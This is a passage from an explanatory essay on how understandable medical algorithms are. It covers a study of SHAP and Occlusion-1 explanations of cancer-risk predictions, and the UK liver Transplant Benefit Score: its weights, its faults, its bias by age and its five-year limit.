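The participants were 94 members of the public, recruited online to represent patients, and 69 British medical students, who represented doctors. Each participant read four patient cases, two with a SHAP chart and two with Occlusion-1. Half of each group saw Occlusion-1 as a chart and the other half as text. After each case, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. The table gives the averages, with a dash in place of a figure that appears to be a misprint in the paper.

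| Explanation | Felt understanding, public | Felt understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 | 4.82 | – |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 | 5.06 | 6.03 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 | 5.41 | 5.66 |

Both groups felt they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP and trusted it more, by about half a point. Rago and colleagues expected this because Occlusion-1 is simpler. But when the researchers separated the formats, participants rated only the text version of Occlusion-1 as significantly easier to understand than the SHAP chart. The researchers concluded that the preference may come from the text format rather than the method.

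For the public, the evidence fits that conclusion. When each person's ratings of the two explanations were compared, the Occlusion-1 chart scored 0.04 points above the SHAP chart, while the text scored 0.80 points above it. For the medical students, the differences were 0.51 and 0.67. Only the second was statistically significant, but the two are so close that they are little evidence of a preference for text. The pattern was reversed in the students' trust ratings, where the Occlusion-1 chart had a significant advantage over SHAP and the text did not. Because the experiment had no text version of SHAP, it can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the format.

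Earlier work on charts and text is also mixed. Rago and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than written ones. Because people can prefer a format they understand less well, it matters whether a study measured what they understood or only what they thought they understood.

### What the percentages meant

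Rago and colleagues measured both. On a new page after each explanation, participants chose one of four descriptions of what its percentages meant. One was correct for SHAP and another for Occlusion-1. Of the other two, one described the percentage as the finding's portion of the predicted risk, and the other as the average risk for patients with that finding.

The published odds imply that a typical member of the public chose correctly about 32% of the time with SHAP and 24% with Occlusion-1. For a typical medical student, the figures were about 24% with SHAP and 39% with Occlusion-1. Guessing would give 25%, and only the students using Occlusion-1 did reliably better than that. Neither group did significantly better with one method than the other.

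These results are poor, especially since the explanation came with a description very similar to the correct answer. Most participants were paying attention, since 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important finding for at least three of the four patients. They could see which bar was longest without knowing what its length measured. Their average ratings of their own understanding, between 5.5 and 6.8 out of 10, barely reflected this misunderstanding.

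The test may have exaggerated the problem. Every participant saw both methods and could easily have mixed up their definitions. The correct answer for SHAP was also an abstract sentence about "different configurations of values for other features". Asking what the patient's risk would be without indigestion would have tested the same knowledge more directly. Rago and colleagues accept that the task may have been too hard, but add that its difficulty casts doubt on how well people understand such explanations.

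### Conclusions a patient might draw

The text format stated that "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%", which many people would read as a relative increase, from about 24% to 32%. The real increase is from 1.1% to 31.9%, or almost thirtyfold. The note above the list explained the percentages, but a patient who skipped it would badly underestimate how alarming the symptom is. Writing "without difficulty swallowing, the estimate would be about 1%, not 32%" would avoid the ambiguity and the needless decimals.

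A patient who understood the arithmetic could still misunderstand what the weights mean for her body. Rago and colleagues call Occlusion-1 actionable because it shows which changes to the input would change the output. But QCancer estimates how likely it is that a patient already has cancer. Taking tablets for indigestion would remove an input worth 22 percentage points, but it wouldn't remove a tumour and might delay the diagnosis. Stopping smoking wouldn't remove an existing cancer either, though it has many benefits.

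The BMI entry is a smaller version of the asthma problem. A patient could take it to mean that being overweight protects her from cancer. A more likely explanation is that undiagnosed cancers make people lose weight, so a low BMI is partly a sign of the disease. A doctor would probably think of this, but a patient may not.

Rago and colleagues did not ask participants about any of these inferences or have them decide whether to refer a patient. Their study measured trust and two kinds of understanding, while the 2022 experiment measured decisions and attitudes but did not show participants the weights. The closest evidence on how understanding relates to decisions comes from a 2023 intensive care experiment by Nagendran and colleagues. Showing doctors which inputs mattered did not improve their prescribing beyond what the recommendation alone did. The doctors' self-reported understanding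 of the explanation did not correlate with how much it influenced them.

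## The UK liver allocation score: a published formula that ranks patients for transplant

Since March 2018, the UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) to decide which adult gets the first offer of many donated livers. A patient who needs a liver can't get around this score, whereas a GP who distrusts QCancer can still refer the patient. The scheme aims to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a short public description by NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme. The weights are public, but patients, doctors and journalists have disputed what the score does and why.

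### Two predictions and a subtraction

The TBS is a patient's predicted survival over five years with the liver on offer, minus her predicted survival over the same period on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper for the committee that oversees the scheme, describes the four models behind these predictions, two for patients with liver cancer and two for patients without. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 inputs about the patient, such as age, type of liver disease and blood tests, and six about the donor.

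Each model computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and turns it into a survival curve:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(s).

S₀(t) is the chance that a baseline patient survives to time t, and it acts much like a bias. A weight of w multiplies the risk of death at any moment by exp(w), which statisticians call the hazard ratio. Removal from the waiting list because of worsening illness counts as a death in the waiting-list prediction, and failure of the new liver counts as one in the post-transplant prediction.

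When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates the TBS of every patient with a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's, and ranks these patients from highest score to lowest. The most urgent patients and several other groups get offers before anyone on this list. The scheme randomly assigns about one liver in ten to a separate list of people with less common conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the patient themselves.

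A patient who ranks high is offered a liver, which their doctors can decline. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers March 2018 to September 2025. In that period, excluding the first wave of Covid-19, about 4,400 livers reached the TBS list, and patients named on it received about 2,400 of them.

### Two invented patients

Suppose two patients have equally poor blood tests, but one is 30 and the other is 62. All the numbers in this example are invented. Poor blood tests have a weight of 1.1 in the waiting-list model, and being over 60 has a weight of 0.7 in both models. The baseline risk of death is a constant 0.10 per year on the list and 0.03 per year after a transplant. The table gives both predictions as average months alive, because the policy calls them "expected survival".

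| | Age 30 | Age 62 |
|---|---|---|
| weighted sum on the waiting list | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| risk on the list, relative to baseline | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| months alive out of 60, without a transplant | 31 | 19 |
| months alive out of 60, with a transplant | 56 | 52 |
| benefit over five years | 25 | 33 |
| benefit over 20 years | 141 | 119 |

The older patient ranks first. The younger patient would do better after a transplant, but over five years this adds only four months to her score, while her better chances of surviving on the waiting list subtract twelve. If survival were counted over 20 years, the younger patient would rank first, even with the same weights.

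### A weight that the committee set to zero

One fault in the real score was visible in the hazard ratio for being in hospital. The 2021 methods paper recommended new weights based on more recent patients. In its model for waiting patients without cancer, the ratio was 0.55, so being in hospital almost halved the predicted risk of death. In the earlier model it was 0.98, or practically no effect.

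This resembles the asthma weight in the pneumonia model. One possible reason is that the sickest hospital patients tended to get a liver quickly, so few of them died while waiting. The statisticians had corrected for this, but perhaps not fully.

Being in hospital also had a hazard ratio of 1.20 after a transplant, so it lowered a patient's score through both survival estimates. If the invented 30-year-old became ill enough to go into hospital, her expected survival without a transplant would rise from 31 to 41 months, and her expected survival with one would fall from 56 to 55. Her benefit would drop from 25 months to 14.

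The new weights took effect on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussions in two committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight on hospital stays to zero for patients without cancer. The recommended models for patients with cancer had no such weight. The 2025 policy still lists "inpatient status" among the inputs, so a patient who read it could reasonably think that a hospital stay affects her rank.

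### Cancer patients and the year 2009

The dispute over the score's results for patients with cancer reached a wide audience in March 2023, when Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised those results in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) responded in July on behalf of transplant clinicians in Leeds and London, in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, and the critics replied in the same issue.

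The scheme's monitoring committee had already raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients received. A second paper with the same title as the methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), reports simulations based on 559 livers and 1,194 registrations from 2018–19. Cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list but received 12% of the livers.

Part of the cause was an input to the original models that few people would think to check, the year in which a patient joined the list. Patients who joined after the period covered by the data had to be assigned a year from within it. The scheme assigned 2006 to patients without cancer and 2009 to patients with cancer. For patients without cancer, 2006 had the highest risk of all the years in the model, which raised their predicted need for a transplant. For cancer patients, 2009 had about half the risk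 of 2010 and two-fifths the risk of 2011, which lowered their predicted need.

In one simulation, the statisticians changed only the year assigned to new cancer patients, from 2009 to 2011. The number of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first rose from 26 to 104. Comparing the contributions to two cancer patients' scores would not have revealed the problem, because the year contributed the same amount to both. To find it, a reader had to compare the constants in different models and know which year the scheme assigned to new patients.

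The update assigned all patients to the latest period, 2013 to 2016. It also took the baseline curves for the waiting list from published studies, because few patients are still waiting after two years and the scheme had too little data of its own. After these changes, cancer patients ranked first for 15% of the livers in the simulation.

No calculation shows what that percentage should be. The group in charge of the update rejected versions that put cancer patients first for fewer than 10% of livers, and versions that put them first for a larger share of livers than their share of the waiting list. These limits were partly a judgement about fairness, and they affected the ranking as much as many of the weights did.

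### Younger patients and the five-year limit

Age is harder to diagnose. According to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, which relays a BBC report, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days before the scheme began, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Younger patients now wait 156 days longer than patients over 60. (The article also says that the gap has grown to over 200 days, perhaps for a different age group.)

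In 2023, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill". In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues quote him alongside the case of a patient named Meredith.

The simulations suggest that this is too strong if taken literally, but the ranking does favour older people. The table compares the share of registered patients in each age group who received a liver in 2018–19 with the share who received one in a simulation where every liver went to the patient ranked first by the recommended version of the score.

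| Age | Real transplants | Simulated ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 55% | 63% |
| 70 and over | 33% | 80% |

The last row covers only 15 people. In the simulation, 78 of the 556 livers went to patients aged 17 to 39, so some of them ranked high enough to receive one.

NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledged before the update that younger patients would get fewer livers, and attributed this to the higher priority for cancer patients, who tend to be older. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the simulation cancer patients received 16 more livers than in the real transplants, while people aged 60 and over received 39 more.

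The five-year limit probably explains some of the rest because, as the two invented patients show, a patient who lives for 40 years after a transplant gets no more credit than one who lives for five. Someone could check every weight and find nothing wrong, because the limit is not a weight. Retraining the models on more patients wouldn't remove the limit, since they would only predict five-year survival more accurately.

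One good reason for a limit is that the data on waiting patients become sparse after two years, so a 20-year prediction would be largely guesswork. A longer limit would also move livers away from older patients who would otherwise die soon. It is a moral question whether a liver should go to the person who would gain the most years or to the one in most immediate danger, and a five-year limit gives more weight to immediate danger than a 20-year limit would.

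The score's designers also chose to have the waiting-list prediction estimate how long a patient would survive without any transplant. The score therefore compares getting this liver with never getting one, although most patients who miss one liver eventually get a later one. Of the people who joined the list in 2023–24, 61% had a transplant within a year. Changing the comparison might not help younger patients, since many of them are well enough to wait. But a patient whom others outrank every time could become too ill for surgery.

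### Published but hard to use

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a transparency record from June 2025, refers readers to the allocation policies for a full description of each algorithm. The liver policy lists the inputs but not their weights, which are in the 2021 methods paper as hazard ratios in long tables.

Even a statistician could not use these tables to settle the argument about age. In the recommended model for waiting patients without cancer, each year of age has a hazard ratio of 0.87, and age squared has a printed hazard ratio of 1.00. The squared term is highly significant, and its ratio appears as 1.00 only because of rounding. Values of 1.0015 and 1.0020 would both be printed as 1.00, but the first would give a 60-year-old about 12% less risk than an otherwise identical 30-year-old, while the second would give the 60-year-old more than three times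 the risk.

Many of the weights also can't be interpreted individually. For patients without cancer, each additional year of age raises the risk after a transplant by about 2.5% at a typical level of creatinine, a kidney test. The age term alone has a hazard ratio of 0.94, which would mean a 6% lower risk per year, but the model also includes an interaction between age and creatinine. NHS Blood and Transplant warns readers about this in the text around the tables.

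The tables also appear to contain a mistake. The paper prints two versions of the updated waiting-list model for patients without cancer, which differ only in whether they include the patient's sex. One gives hazard ratios of 62.85 for bilirubin, a blood test of liver function, and 2.49 for creatinine. The other, which is the recommended version, gives 2.45 for bilirubin and 61.58 for creatinine. The older model had 2.25 for creatinine, so the labels in the recommended version are almost certainly swapped. Someone who used the numbers as printed would calculate that doubling a patient's creatinine multiplies the risk by 17, when the correct figure is about 1.9.

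Simple summaries can also mislead patients about what affects their score. *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, published when the scheme started by PSC Support, a charity for people with a rare liver disease, lists "time on Waiting List" among the things that the score takes into account. Most people would take this to mean that a longer wait improves their position. But in the original model for patients without cancer, waiting time had a hazard ratio of 1.00 after a transplant and was far from statistically significant. The current policy does not include it among the score's inputs.

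Attia and colleagues open their letter by arguing that transparent algorithms are easy to explain, so patients and clinicians can understand the basis for a decision. The TBS shows that publishing the weights is not enough to make a decision understandable. The apartment experiments suggest that many laypeople would struggle even with a much shorter formula.

Meredith learned how the score treated her age from a calculator app made by a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the TBS. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that it is a myth that such algorithms are inscrutable, since a patient cares mainly about how the system behaves in her own case and can see this without understanding its internals. They are right that a patient learns more from trying out different ages than from a table of hazard ratios. But the app can show her only that her score would change with age. To argue that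 the score is unfair, she also needs to know that it leaves out everything after five years.

### Monitoring and appeals

The health service defends the scheme mainly by its results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years while survival after transplant did not worsen. They add that the service will investigate signs that the score puts some patients at a disadvantage.

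The longer record is less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The yearly figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. The ages of patients who receive livers through the national scheme have changed significantly (p = 0.0007). Total deaths can't show whether that change is fair, because a scheme can save more lives overall while making some groups worse off.

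Monitoring also revealed a fault that people could not have found by reading the formula. On 11 September 2019, a software update for kidney and pancreas allocation introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared on the ranked list and took eight days to remove.

Patients can question their position through their doctors, a patient group or NHS Blood and Transplant. According to its transparency record, everyone who does so receives an explanation of why the service accepted or rejected the challenge. This could work well for a patient whose record has a mistyped creatinine value, because correcting it changes only her own score. A patient who objects to the five-year limit has to persuade the advisory group to change what the score predicts for everyone, and any extra livers for her age group would otherwise have gone to other patients on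 the list.
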